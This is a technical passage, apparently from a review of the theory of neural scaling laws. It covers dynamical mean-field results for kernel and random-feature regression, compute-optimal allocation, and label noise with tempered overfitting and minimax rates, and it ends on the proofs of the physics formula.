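The response functions depend only on the time elapsed since the push, so a Fourier transform turns the integrals over past times into products. Let $\mathcal R_1(\omega)$ be the factor by which training on a sample multiplies the component of frequency $\omega$ in that sample's error, and let $\mathcal R_3(\omega)$ be the corresponding factor for a feature. They satisfy

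$$\mathcal R_1 = 1-\frac1n\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k\mathcal R_1\mathcal R_3}{i\omega+\lambda_k\mathcal R_1\mathcal R_3}, \qquad \mathcal R_3 = 1-\frac1m\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k\mathcal R_1\mathcal R_3}{i\omega+\lambda_k\mathcal R_1\mathcal R_3}.$$

The average weight error in direction $k$ is $H_k(t)\,w_k$, and the transform of $H_k$ is $1/(i\omega+\lambda_k\mathcal R_1\mathcal R_3)$.

These equations become familiar if we define $\kappa(\omega) = i\omega/(\mathcal R_1\mathcal R_3)$ and use the soft count of learned directions, $K = \sum_k\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$:

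$$i\omega = \kappa\Bigl(1-\frac Kn\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac Km\Bigr), \qquad i\omega\,\mathcal H_k(\omega) = \frac{\kappa}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

For infinite $m$, the first equation is the effective-ridge equation with $i\omega$ in place of $\delta/n$, and the second gives the unlearned fraction. Each frequency corresponds to a ridge problem with an imaginary ridge, as expected from the random-stopping identity.

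The error is quadratic, so it needs two frequencies and two values of $\kappa$. For infinite $m$ the equations for the correlation functions reduce to

$$(i\omega)(i\omega')\,\mathcal C_0(\omega,\omega') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_k\lambda_kw_k^2\frac{\kappa\,\kappa'}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)(\lambda_k+\kappa')}, \qquad \gamma = \frac1n\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)(\lambda_k+\kappa')},$$

with $\kappa' = \kappa(\omega')$. An inverse transform in both frequencies gives the error at any time.

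With infinite $n$ there is a shortcut. Multiplying the weight coordinates by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ makes the matrix $M$ symmetric, and squaring the exponential of a symmetric matrix only doubles the time. Hence

$$E(t) = \sum_k\lambda_kw_k^2\,H_k(2t).$$

### Late and early times

The end of training corresponds to the limit $\omega \to 0$, where $K$ tends to the smaller of $n$ and $m$, and $H_k$ tends to $\kappa/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$. With fewer samples than parameters, $\mathcal R_1$ vanishes, so the student fits each sample exactly. The two-frequency formula becomes the ridgeless replica formula. Bordelon and colleagues also check this agreement for finite $n$ and $m$, and conclude that the order of the late-time and large-size limits doesn't matter. This conclusion comes from comparing formulas derived by non-rigorous calculations, so it is weaker than a proof that the limits can be exchanged.

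High frequencies determine the start. To first order,

$$H_k(t) \approx e^{-\lambda_kt}+\Bigl(\frac1n+\frac1m\Bigr)\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j}{\lambda_k}\Bigl[1-(1+\lambda_kt)\,e^{-\lambda_kt}\Bigr].$$

The correction is positive and grows from zero during training, so having finitely many samples and parameters slows learning. It has the variance-limited scaling, $1/n$ and $1/m$, for every spectrum. Comparing models of different sizes early in training therefore gives an exponent of 1, while the same comparison at the end of training gives $\beta-1$.

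Reusing the same samples also opens a gap between training and test error, which is of order $1/n$ early in training. In simulations with 128 samples, larger models trained faster, but their test error could not fall below a limit set by the number of samples. Once $m$ exceeded $n$, the training error eventually fell exponentially while the test error levelled off. The test error can also rise again during training, which makes early stopping useful.

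### One cut-off for all three bottlenecks

In all three laws the error is roughly the signal beyond a cut-off direction, which Bordelon and colleagues call $k_*$. A finite $n$ or $m$ puts the cut-off at a multiple of $n$ or $m$. Direction $k$ takes a time of about $1/\lambda_k = k^\alpha$ to learn, so a finite $t$ puts the cut-off near $t^{1/\alpha}$:

| Bottleneck | Cut-off $k_*$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
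| Samples | $n$ | $n^{-(\beta-1)}$ |
| Parameters | $m$ | $m^{-(\beta-1)}$ |
| Time | $t^{1/\alpha}$ | $t^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}$ |

For very easy tasks the picture fails for $n$ and $m$, whose exponents stop at $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$.

In the simulations with $\beta = 1.5$, $\alpha = 1.25$ and many samples, the error followed the time law until it reached a plateau that depended on $m$. The gap between finite and very large models shrank as $1/m$ early in training, and the plateau fell as $m^{-0.5}$. Swapping $n$ and $m$ gave the same pattern. The mean-field curves followed the simulations closely throughout, including the transitions between bottlenecks, which the three separate power laws do not describe. With unlimited samples, the bottleneck shifts from time to parameters at around $t = m^\alpha$, or about 430 for a model with 128 parameters.

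The same theory covers one-pass SGD, which uses fresh samples at every step, so the number of samples is not a separate bottleneck and training and test error are equal on average. Small batches add noise to the error but don't produce a plateau. With small enough steps, the dynamics match gradient flow on unlimited data.

### How to divide a computing budget

Suppose that samples are plentiful and each training step costs an amount proportional to $m$, so that the total cost is $C = mt$. Bordelon and colleagues approximate the error as a sum of the single-bottleneck terms:

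$$E \approx m^{-(\beta-1)}+t^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}, \qquad t = \frac Cm .$$

At the minimum, the two terms are a constant multiple of each other, so $t \propto m^\alpha$. Hence

$$m \propto C^{1/(1+\alpha)}, \qquad t \propto C^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}, \qquad E \propto C^{-(\beta-1)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

For a given budget, the best model has just enough parameters for the directions it has time to learn. The best split between model size and training time depends only on the spectrum, while the error also depends on the task. For $\alpha=2$, a budget a thousand times larger should go into a model 10 times larger and training 100 times longer. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the two growth factors become equal. In one line of their appendix, Bordelon and colleagues give the exponent for $m$ in place of the one for $t$, but the main text has the correct rule.

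They tested it on models with 32 to 1,024 parameters, and the lowest error at each compute budget followed the predicted power law for different spectra. They also found that using the computation to train one larger model works better than averaging several small ones, because averaging leaves the bias unchanged.

Adding the terms is an approximation, because the mean-field error is not a sum of separate contributions. For $\alpha=\beta=2$ the shortcut for infinite $n$ gives the whole transition in closed form. Write $E_m = \pi^2/(4m)$ for the error at the end of training and $E_t = \sqrt{\pi}/(2\sqrt{2t})$ for the error of an infinite model. Then

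$$E = \frac{E_m}{2}\,(1+\operatorname{erf}z)+E_t\,e^{-z^2}, \qquad z = \frac{E_m}{2\sqrt\pi\,E_t},$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The simple sum $E_m+E_t$ is always too high, but by at most about 30 per cent. It is worst during the transition, since it keeps a slowly falling time term while the true error approaches its plateau exponentially. Minimising the sum gives a model about a third too large, which raises the error by only 2 per cent.

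When $\beta < \alpha+1$, the exponents of the rule do not depend on the approximation. For large $m$, the equation for $\kappa$ then implies that $E$ is $m^{-(\beta-1)}$ times a function of $t/m^\alpha$, and any error of this form leads to $t \propto m^\alpha$.

When $\beta > \alpha+1$, the sum of the two single-bottleneck terms can miss the main part of the error. Expanding $H_k(2t)$ in $1/m$ gives an extra term proportional to $t^{-(1-1/\alpha)}/m$, which comes from the leading directions and is absent when there is only one bottleneck. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=4$ and $m=t=100$, this sum is about $5.6\times10^{-4}$, but the full error is about $1.4\times10^{-3}$. In *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) recover the mean-field results with random matrix theory. They note that finite model size and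 SGD noise can make the error fall more slowly with time than the simplest calculation predicts.

For tasks with $\beta$ below $\alpha+1$, a theorem now supports both the time exponent and the sum. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, study gradient descent on Gaussian inputs with noisy labels. For $t$ up to about $n^\alpha$, they prove that the average excess error is of the same order as

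$$m^{-(\beta-1)}+t^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}+\frac{\min(m,\,t^{1/\alpha})}{n} .$$

The first two terms are the same as in the compute rule. The third comes from label noise and is the number of learned directions divided by the number of samples. The theorem holds up to constant factors, so the 30 per cent discrepancy in the example does not contradict it.

### Noise during training and the best time to stop

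Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, include weight decay, which Bordelon and colleagues leave out. They also add random noise to the weights at every moment of training. This kind of training, called Langevin dynamics, is a simple model of the randomness in SGD. Their student has no random projection and shares all its features with the teacher.

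Because only the data are random, the theory needs just one response function and one correlation function. Each direction obeys its own equation, with a memory term whose Fourier transform is $\mathcal R_1$. All directions share this memory, so the slow directions also delay the fast ones. At infinite time and without kicks, the theory reproduces the error formula of Canatar and colleagues.

With kicks the error first falls and then rises. The bias shrinks as the student learns the teacher, while the variance grows as noise accumulates in more and more directions. To find the best stopping time, Kramp and colleagues ignore the randomness of the data and take weight decay to be weak. Let the kicks have variance $2T$ per unit of time, where $T$ is called the temperature. For an isotropic teacher with unit weights,

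$$E(t) \approx \sum_k\lambda_k\,e^{-2\lambda_kt}+T\sum_k\bigl(1-e^{-2\lambda_kt}\bigr).$$

Longer training improves the directions with $\lambda_k$ above $T$ and makes those with $\lambda_k$ below $T$ worse. For a power-law spectrum the two effects balance at

$$t^* = \frac{\alpha-1}{2\alpha T} .$$

The best stopping time is inversely proportional to the temperature and does not depend on the number of samples or directions. Simulations with 100 samples and 100 directions, averaged over 5,000 datasets, agreed with this formula. Stronger weight decay kept the error from growing late in training but hardly changed the position or depth of the minimum.

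Kramp and colleagues sum the squared errors over the samples, so one unit of their time equals $n$ units here. The stopping time is independent of $n$ in either convention, provided the temperature in that convention stays fixed. The lowest error does not improve with more samples at fixed $T$ in the formula above, but in their convention it falls as $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, because more samples strengthen the gradient while the kicks stay the same.

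Their error formulas also contain a negative correction proportional to $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$, which they identify with the parameter law of Bordelon and colleagues. The exponents match, but the correction subtracts the signal in directions beyond the $d$-th, which do not exist in their model, whereas the parameter law describes error from signal that the student has too few parameters to represent.

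The independence from $n$ holds only for kicks of fixed strength. Label noise has nearly the same effect as a temperature of $\sigma^2/n$, which falls as the training set grows. For a general teacher, balancing bias against noise gives $t^* \propto T^{-\alpha/\beta}$. Substituting $T = \sigma^2/n$ gives $t^* \propto n^{\alpha/\beta}$, so with noisy labels a larger dataset justifies longer training. Lin, Wu and Bartlett derive the same stopping time from their theorem for models with enough parameters.

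## Do the power laws survive noisy labels?

With noisy labels, the test error of a ridgeless student stops following a power law in $n$ and levels off at a constant proportional to the noise variance. Tuning the ridge to the number of samples restores a power law, but with a smaller exponent than without noise. If the noise is weak, these effects appear only when $n$ is large, so a single learning curve can show the noiseless exponent first and a different one later.

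### The error that noise adds

Let the student again have infinitely many parameters. The labels are now $y = X^\top w+\varepsilon$, where the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The ridge solution is linear in the labels, so the noise shifts the student's weights by $X(X^\top X+\delta I)^{-1}\varepsilon$, whatever the teacher. The shift averages to zero and therefore adds a separate term to the excess error:

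$$\sigma^2\operatorname{Tr}\bigl[\Lambda XX^\top(XX^\top+\delta I)^{-2}\bigr] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta}\operatorname{Tr}G, \qquad G = \delta\,\Lambda^{1/2}(XX^\top+\delta I)^{-1}\Lambda^{1/2}.$$

This $G$ is the matrix from the replica calculation, whose average trace is $q = n\kappa-\delta$. On average, then, the noise adds $\sigma^2(n\,d\kappa/d\delta-1)$. Multiplying the equation for $\kappa$ by $\kappa$ gives $n\kappa = \delta+\sum_k\kappa\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$, and differentiating this with respect to $\delta$ gives

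$$\frac{d\kappa}{d\delta} = \frac{1}{n-S}, \qquad S = \sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}.$$

The full excess error is therefore

$$E = \frac{1}{1-S/n}\sum_k\lambda_kw_k^2\,\frac{\kappa^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}+\sigma^2\,\frac{S}{n-S}.$$

*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) uses the same expression. $S$ is another soft count of the learned directions, a little smaller than $K$, and $S/n$ is the fraction $\gamma$ from the noiseless formula. The noise does not change $\kappa$. When $S$ is much smaller than $n$, the new term is about $\sigma^2S/n$, the usual error from estimating $S$ weights from $n$ noisy measurements.

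### Why the ridgeless error stops falling

Without a ridge, a power-law spectrum gives $S/n \to 1-1/\alpha$. The noise term then tends to

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-1/\alpha}{1/\alpha} = \sigma^2(\alpha-1),$$

which does not depend on $n$. Each new sample brings new noise, and a student that fits every label exactly has to fit that noise too.

Fitting noisy labels adds little test error when there are enough low-variance directions to absorb the noise. With $d$ directions of equal variance, for example, the noise adds $\sigma^2n/(d-n)$, which is negligible when $d$ is far above $n$. Under a power-law spectrum, a fixed share of the noise always ends up in directions that affect predictions on new inputs, which puts a floor under the test error. The share grows with $\alpha$, so a steeper spectrum raises the floor.

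Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found this constant and called the behaviour tempered overfitting, as distinct from benign overfitting, where the excess error still goes to zero, and catastrophic overfitting, where it goes to infinity. Power-law spectra give tempered overfitting, with a total test error of $\alpha\sigma^2$. Overfitting can be benign for spectra that decay only slightly faster than $1/k$, and is catastrophic for spectra like that of the Gaussian kernel. The Laplace kernel in $D$ dimensions has $\alpha = 1+1/D$, so its excess error levels off at $\sigma^2/D$. Simulations with Gaussian features and about a thousand samples agreed with $\alpha\sigma^2$.

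The theorem of Mallinar and colleagues concerns the limit of the physics formula, so it does not by itself prove that the true error has a floor. Two other results bound the error directly, one from below and one from above. Li, Zhang and Lin, in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, show under mild conditions that the error of a kernel method that fits its data exactly falls more slowly than any power of $n$. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) proves that the noise adds at most a constant plus a term of order $1/n$, for features whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, derive the kernel's spectrum from power-law input data instead of assuming it. For $\alpha$ above 1, they also find that the error plateaus without a ridge and that the noise term vanishes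 under a fixed ridge.

In the worked example with $\alpha=\beta=2$, a noise variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ gives a floor of 0.01. The signal error, $\pi^2/(4n)$, falls to the same value at $n\approx247$, where the total excess error is 0.02. Adding another 10,000 samples would still leave the total above 0.01.

### How a tuned ridge restores the decay

A ridge keeps the student from fitting the weaker directions, which reduces the noise term but leaves more of the signal unlearned. For $\beta-1$ below $2\alpha$ and a ridge large enough that $S$ is well below $n$, the two parts scale as

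$$\text{signal: } \kappa^{(\beta-1)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{noise: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\kappa^{-1/\alpha}.$$

They balance when

$$\kappa \propto \Bigl(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigr)^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad E \propto \Bigl(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigr)^{(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

The student now learns about $(n/\sigma^2)^{1/\beta}$ directions instead of $n$. Since $\kappa\approx\delta/n$ here, the best $\delta$ scales as $n^{1-\alpha/\beta}$ at fixed noise. The best $\delta$ therefore grows with $n$ when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, shrinks when $\beta$ is smaller, and stays constant for an isotropic teacher. Early stopping achieves the same balance at a time of about $1/\kappa$, which gives the $n^{\alpha/\beta}$ scaling found earlier.

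In the worked example the best ridge is exactly $\sigma^2$ if the noise is Gaussian. The average error depends on the teacher only through its squared weights, so a teacher with unit weights is as hard to learn as one with independent standard Gaussian weights. For such random teachers, Bayes' rule gives the estimate with the lowest average error, and that estimate is the ridge solution with $\delta=\sigma^2$. This is the matched case that Sollich studied, where the error is $q = n\kappa-\sigma^2$. Solving for $\kappa$ gives

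$$E \approx \frac{\pi}{4n}\left(\frac\pi2+\sqrt{\frac{\pi^2}{4}+4n\sigma^2}\right).$$

For small $n$ this is the noiseless $\pi^2/(4n)$, and for large $n$ it is $\pi\sigma/(2\sqrt n)$.

| Samples | No noise, no ridge | Noise, no ridge | Noise, $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0247 | 0.0347 | 0.0323 |
| 247 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0162 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 | 0.0017 |

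With 10,000 samples, the tuned student learns only about 1,450 directions, and its error is a sixth of the ridgeless student's. But with noisy labels, halving the error takes about four times as many samples, up from twice as many without noise.

*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) finds that fitting the training data exactly, with no ridge, can be optimal for power-law tasks when noise isn't dominant. The formula above implies that, for $\beta$ between $\alpha$ and $2\alpha+1$, no positive ridge helps if $\sigma^2$ is at most $(\beta-\alpha)/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$ times the noiseless error. For $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=3$, this limit is half the noiseless error. The noiseless error keeps falling as the training set grows, so any fixed amount of noise eventually makes a ridge worthwhile.

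### The minimax rate

Statisticians knew the exponent $(\beta-1)/\beta$ as a minimax rate long before the physics calculations. A learning method's worst-case error over a class of problems is its largest error on any problem in the class. The minimax error is the lowest worst-case error that any method achieves, and the minimax rate describes how it falls with $n$.

Caponnetto and De Vito (2007), in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, take a class in which the eigenvalues are within constant factors of $k^{-\alpha}$, the noise has light tails, and the teacher satisfies

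$$\sum_k\lambda_k^{1-c}\,w_k^2 \le R, \qquad 1\le c\le2.$$

For $c$ above 1, they prove that the minimax rate is $n^{-\alpha c/(\alpha c+1)}$ and that ridge regression attains it with $\delta/n\propto n^{-\alpha/(\alpha c+1)}$. A power-law teacher meets the condition for every allowed $c$ below $(\beta-1)/\alpha$. At $c=(\beta-1)/\alpha$, the exponent $\alpha c/(\alpha c+1)$ equals $(\beta-1)/\beta$.

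Their upper bound contains the same trade-off as the balance above. Its main terms are $(\delta/n)^c$ for the signal and $\sigma^2/n$ times an "effective dimension" for the noise. The effective dimension is the soft count $K$ with $\delta/n$ in place of $\kappa$.

The lower bound must hold for every method, so its proof assumes no particular algorithm. Caponnetto and De Vito construct a set of roughly $\exp(\epsilon^{-1/(\alpha c)})$ teachers, any two of which differ by an error of about $\epsilon$. One noisy label provides information of order $\epsilon$ for distinguishing two of them, so $n$ labels provide about $n\epsilon$. Identifying the right teacher requires as much information as the logarithm of their number, $\epsilon^{-1/(\alpha c)}$. If $n\epsilon$ is smaller than that, every method fails on some teacher in the set. Setting these two quantities equal gives the rate.

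The exponent is smaller than the noiseless $\beta-1$ because noise limits the information in each label. Without noise, that limit disappears, since two teachers that give even slightly different labels can be told apart with certainty. Estimating even one weight from noisy labels leaves an error of about $\sigma^2/n$, so the exponent cannot exceed 1, however easy the task.

A worst-case bound does not directly describe a learning curve, because the hardest teacher can change with $n$, while a learning curve follows a single teacher. Caponnetto and De Vito address this by also proving that, for any method, there is a fixed problem in the class whose error is at least of the order of a power law for infinitely many $n$, with an exponent arbitrarily close to the minimax one.

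The restriction $c\ge1$ excludes hard tasks, including every isotropic teacher. The worked example has $c = 1/2$, so it is excluded. The upper bound requires $\delta/n$ to be at least of order $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is $n^{-2/3}$ in the example, but the best choice there is of order $n^{-1}$, which is too small. *On the Asymptotic Learning Curves of Kernel Ridge Regression under Power-law Decay* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2023) proves the rates for such teachers too, without assuming Gaussian features. For the example, the Bayesian argument already shows that no method has a lower average error over random teachers.

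At the other end, ridge regression cannot exploit $\beta$ above $2\alpha+1$. Its tuned exponent stays at $2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$, an effect known as saturation.

### Fewer parameters instead of a ridge

A student with $m$ parameters can fit noise in at most $m$ directions, so a small model also limits the damage. For $m<n$ and no ridge, the noise simply adds to the signal outside the student's subspace, and

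$$E \approx \frac{E_m+\sigma^2m/n}{1-m/n}.$$

In the example with 10,000 samples, the error is lowest at about 1,350 parameters, where it is 0.0037. This is well below the infinite ridgeless student's error of 0.0102, but about twice the error with a tuned ridge.

Defilippis and colleagues work out the exponents for every combination of ridge and model size. The error levels off only if the ridge is too weak to matter and $m$ grows at least as fast as $n$. They also find the smallest model that reaches the minimax rate. For $\beta$ below $\alpha+1$, it has about $n^{1/\beta}$ parameters, one for each direction worth learning, and it needs no ridge. One-pass SGD can also control the noise without a ridge.

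For easier tasks, the model needs more parameters than there are directions worth learning, because the parameter-limited error falls too slowly as the model grows. For $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, the smallest sufficient model has about $n^{0.5}$ parameters, whereas an earlier bound by Rudi and Rosasco required $n^{0.625}$.

### From noiseless to noisy exponents

Cui and colleagues mapped all the exponents for a student with unlimited parameters. As before, $\delta/n$ shrinks as $n^{-\ell}$, and $a = \min(\beta-1,\,2\alpha)$ is the noiseless exponent. Label noise adds the right-hand column to the rates already given, which makes four regimes:

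| Ridge | Signal error dominates | Noise dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, $\ell\ge\alpha$ | $E\propto n^{-a}$ | $E\propto\sigma^2$, no decay |
| Strong, $0<\ell<\alpha$ | $E\propto n^{-\ell a/\alpha}$ | $E\propto\sigma^2n^{-(1-\ell/\alpha)}$ |

With a weak ridge, the change from left to right comes at $n$ of about $\sigma^{-2/a}$. The noise term is there from the start, but at small $n$ the signal error is much larger and hides it. With a strong ridge, the crossover comes later, at about

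$$n \approx \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/(\ell(1+a)/\alpha-1)},$$

and for $\ell$ below $\alpha/(1+a)$ it never comes, because the signal error then falls more slowly than the noise term. In the worked example, $\ell=1.5$ gives an exponent of 0.75 that drops to 0.25 at around 10,000 samples. With $\ell=1$, a constant $\delta$, both exponents are 0.5 and there is no change of slope.

The tuned ridge lies on the boundary between the strong-ridge regimes, at $\ell = \alpha/(1+a)$, where the error decays with exponent $a/(1+a)$. Cui and colleagues' expression for the tuned error simplifies to $(\sigma^2/n)^{a/(1+a)}$, a power law with a small prefactor. They remark that the tuned error is not a power law at intermediate sample sizes, but this is because they write the ridge as $n^{-\ell}$ without a prefactor, so the effect of a small $\sigma^2$ has to appear in the exponent.

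One curve can also pass through three regimes. For $\alpha=2.5$, $\beta=3.5$ and a constant ridge of $10^{-4}$, Cui and colleagues show curves at several noise levels. When $\sigma=0.01$, the predicted exponent is 2.5 at first, then 0 on a plateau, and finally 0.6, once the ridge is strong enough to suppress the noise. A plateau in a measured curve may therefore be temporary. When $\sigma=0.001$, the ridge takes effect before the noise does, and the exponents are 2.5, 1 and 0.6.

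Cui and colleagues show that noise explains why Spigler's and Bordelon's groups had reported exponents better than the minimax ones. Both groups used noiseless labels with no ridge or a fixed one, which puts them in the left column of the table, while the minimax theorem assumes noisy labels and a tuned ridge. With the same noise and ridge, the Gaussian calculation gives exactly the minimax exponent. Spigler and colleagues had attributed the difference to typical teachers being easier than the worst case. But Cui and colleagues also recover both strong-ridge exponents from earlier worst-case bounds, at least for $\ell$ up to 1, so for these power laws the typical teacher is as hard as the worst one.

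### Experiments on real data

Cui and colleagues tested the map on three datasets, adding Gaussian noise to the labels. From MNIST they used 70,000 handwritten digits, labelled $+1$ if even and $-1$ if odd. From Fashion-MNIST they used 14,702 images of T-shirts and coats, also labelled $\pm1$. The third dataset lists 81 attributes of 21,263 superconducting materials, and the task is to predict the critical temperature. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the kernel's eigenvalues and the labels, not from the learning curves, so the slopes are real predictions:

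| Data | Kernel | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Noiseless exponent | Noisy exponent, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | polynomial | 1.3 | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| MNIST | polynomial | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Superconductors | Gaussian | 2.7 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The ridgeless experiments support the theory well. Both image datasets showed the plateau when the noise was strong. On Fashion-MNIST, the curves for noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 1 each followed the noiseless slope at first and then flattened. On MNIST, the curve without noise followed the noiseless slope, the curve for standard deviation 1 flattened at larger $n$, and the curve for 0.5 fell between these two.

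The tests with a tuned ridge are less decisive, because the two predicted slopes differ by only 0.05 to 0.1. MNIST seemed to follow the noisy slope at both noise levels. Fashion-MNIST showed only the noiseless slope, and Cui and colleagues could not clearly tell which slope applied to the superconductor data. They also chose the fitting range for each power law by eye, and the estimates shift somewhat with that choice.

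Such small exponents also delay the crossover. With $a = 0.34$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate $\sigma^{-2/a}$, which ignores constants, is about 760,000 samples. That is more than ten times the size of MNIST, so an MNIST experiment with this little noise would probably show only the noiseless exponent.

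## Has the physics formula been proved?

The formula has been proved for Gaussian inputs. *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) gave the first theorem for infinitely many directions, but for power-law teachers it covered only very easy tasks. Misiakiewicz and Saeed then proved the formula for tasks of any difficulty, and Defilippis and colleagues proved a version for finitely many parameters. Most of these results need a positive ridge, but the ridge can be small enough to leave the exponents unchanged.

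### A fixed matrix in place of a random one

The replica method gives the average error over training sets, while a student has only one training set. To describe the error on that one, the proofs use a deterministic equivalent, which here is a fixed matrix that can stand in for a random one. For the inverse in the ridge solution it is

$$\delta\,(XX^\top+\delta I)^{-1} \;\approx\; \kappa\,(\Lambda+\kappa I)^{-1}.$$

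The two matrices have nearly the same trace after each is multiplied by any fixed positive semidefinite matrix. For Gaussian inputs and a constant ridge, Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that the two traces differ by a relative error of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. The eigenvalues of the two matrices still differ. When $d$ is much larger than $n$, most eigenvalues on the left are exactly 1, while those on the right, $\kappa/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$, rise gradually from near 0 to near 1.

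The fixed matrix comes from a leave-one-out argument. Let $R = (XX^\top+\delta I)^{-1}$, and let $R_i$ be the same inverse without the sample $x_i$. Then

$$I = \delta R+\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top R = \delta R+\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{x_ix_i^\top R_i}{1+x_i^\top R_ix_i}.$$

So far everything is exact. The gain is that $x_i$ and $R_i$ are independent. For a fixed $R_i$, the number $x_i^\top R_ix_i$ has mean $\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda R_i)$, and the Hanson–Wright inequality shows that large deviations from this mean are exponentially unlikely. Now replace the number by its mean, ignore the small difference between $R_i$ and $R$, and write $\tau$ for the average of $\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda R)$. Since $x_ix_i^\top$ averages to $\Lambda$,

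$$I \approx \Bigl(\delta I+\frac{n}{1+\tau}\Lambda\Bigr)\langle R\rangle .$$

Setting $\kappa = \delta(1+\tau)/n$ turns this into the deterministic equivalent. Multiplying by $\Lambda$ and taking the trace then gives the familiar equation for $\kappa$.

The proofs use algebra close to that of the 2020 derivation that adds one sample at a time, but they also bound two fluctuations which that derivation ignored. The first is the variation of $x_i^\top R_ix_i$ from one input to the next, which the Hanson–Wright inequality bounds. The second is the variation of the trace from one training set to another. To bound it, Misiakiewicz and Saeed reveal the samples one at a time and follow the expected trace given the samples revealed so far. Each sample shifts this expectation a little, and the shifts average to zero, so they mostly cancel. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum.

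Replicas play no part in these proofs, so the continuation to zero copies and the choice of saddle point need no justification.

One difficulty remains because the test error is quadratic in the inverse. The 2020 papers obtained the quadratic term by differentiating the average of a linear one. A proof must justify this step, because two functions can be close while their derivatives are far apart. Cheng and Montanari estimate the derivative from differences between nearby values and bound the higher derivatives, which makes their error bound slightly worse. Misiakiewicz and Saeed apply the leave-one-out argument directly to the quadratic expression.

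### Why n proportional to d was not enough

Theorems already covered the case where $n$ is proportional to $d$. Hastie and colleagues (2022) bounded the difference between the true error and the formula's prediction at finite $n$ and $d$, as long as $n/d$ stays between two constants. Loureiro and colleagues (2021) proved the same formula for independent Gaussian features in the proportional limit.

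These results don't cover an infinite power-law spectrum. Random matrix theorems of this type usually assume that a fixed share of the eigenvalues stays away from zero as $d$ grows, but under a power law the share above any fixed positive level shrinks to zero. Cheng and Montanari's version of the proportional case scales the largest eigenvalue to 1 and requires every eigenvalue to be at least $1/M$ for a constant $M$. For $\alpha=2$ and 10,000 directions, the smallest eigenvalue is $10^{-8}$, so $M$ would have to be at least $10^8$, and the error bound gets worse as $M$ grows.

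Hastie and colleagues also bound the absolute difference between the true error and the formula, but this bound is uninformative once the true error is smaller than it. A relative bound, by contrast, constrains the exponent. If the formula is accurate to within a fraction $\epsilon$, the exponent measured between $n$ and $2n$ samples is off by at most about $3\epsilon$.

### What Cheng and Montanari proved

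Their theorem allows $d$ to be infinite. It assumes that the rescaled coordinates $x_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ are independent with tails no heavier than Gaussian, or that they satisfy a related concentration property. Gaussian inputs meet both conditions. The conclusions hold with probability $1-O(n^{-D})$ for any chosen $D$.

For a power-law spectrum they obtain exact constants. Let $\delta = \nu n^{1-\alpha}$ with $\nu$ fixed, which keeps the explicit ridge comparable to the implicit one. Then $\kappa \approx cn^{-\alpha}$, and label noise adds

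$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\nu/c)(\alpha-1)}{1+(\nu/c)(\alpha-1)}, \qquad 1 = \frac\nu c+C\,c^{-1/\alpha},$$

with the same constant $C$ as before. When $\nu$ is small this is close to $\sigma^2(\alpha-1)$, the floor that the physics formula predicts for a ridgeless student. For $\alpha=2$, choosing $\nu=\pi^2/2$ lowers the floor from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/3$. A ridge that shrinks this fast can lower the floor but can't remove it.

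They also prove the formula for the noise term without a ridge, which establishes the floor $\sigma^2(\alpha-1)$, including its constant. The bound on the relative error shrinks very slowly, at order $n^{-1/15}$, which is still about 0.4 at a million samples.

If the spectrum instead has the form $\lambda_k \propto k^{-1}(1+\log k)^{-2}$ and the ridge is sufficiently small, the noise term is about $\sigma^2/\log n$. This vanishes as $n$ grows, but at a million samples it is still about 7 per cent of the noise variance.

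For the signal, the theorem requires $\sum_k w_k^2/\lambda_k$ to be finite. Under the power-law assumptions this means $\beta > 2\alpha+1$, so the theorem covers only the very easy tasks, where the exponent has reached its cap of $2\alpha$. It excludes every isotropic teacher. (A remark in the paper gives a rate of $n^{-\alpha}$ for the signal, but the paper's formula gives $n^{-2\alpha}$ under this condition.) Cheng and Montanari regard the condition as an artefact of the proof.

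### Tasks of any difficulty

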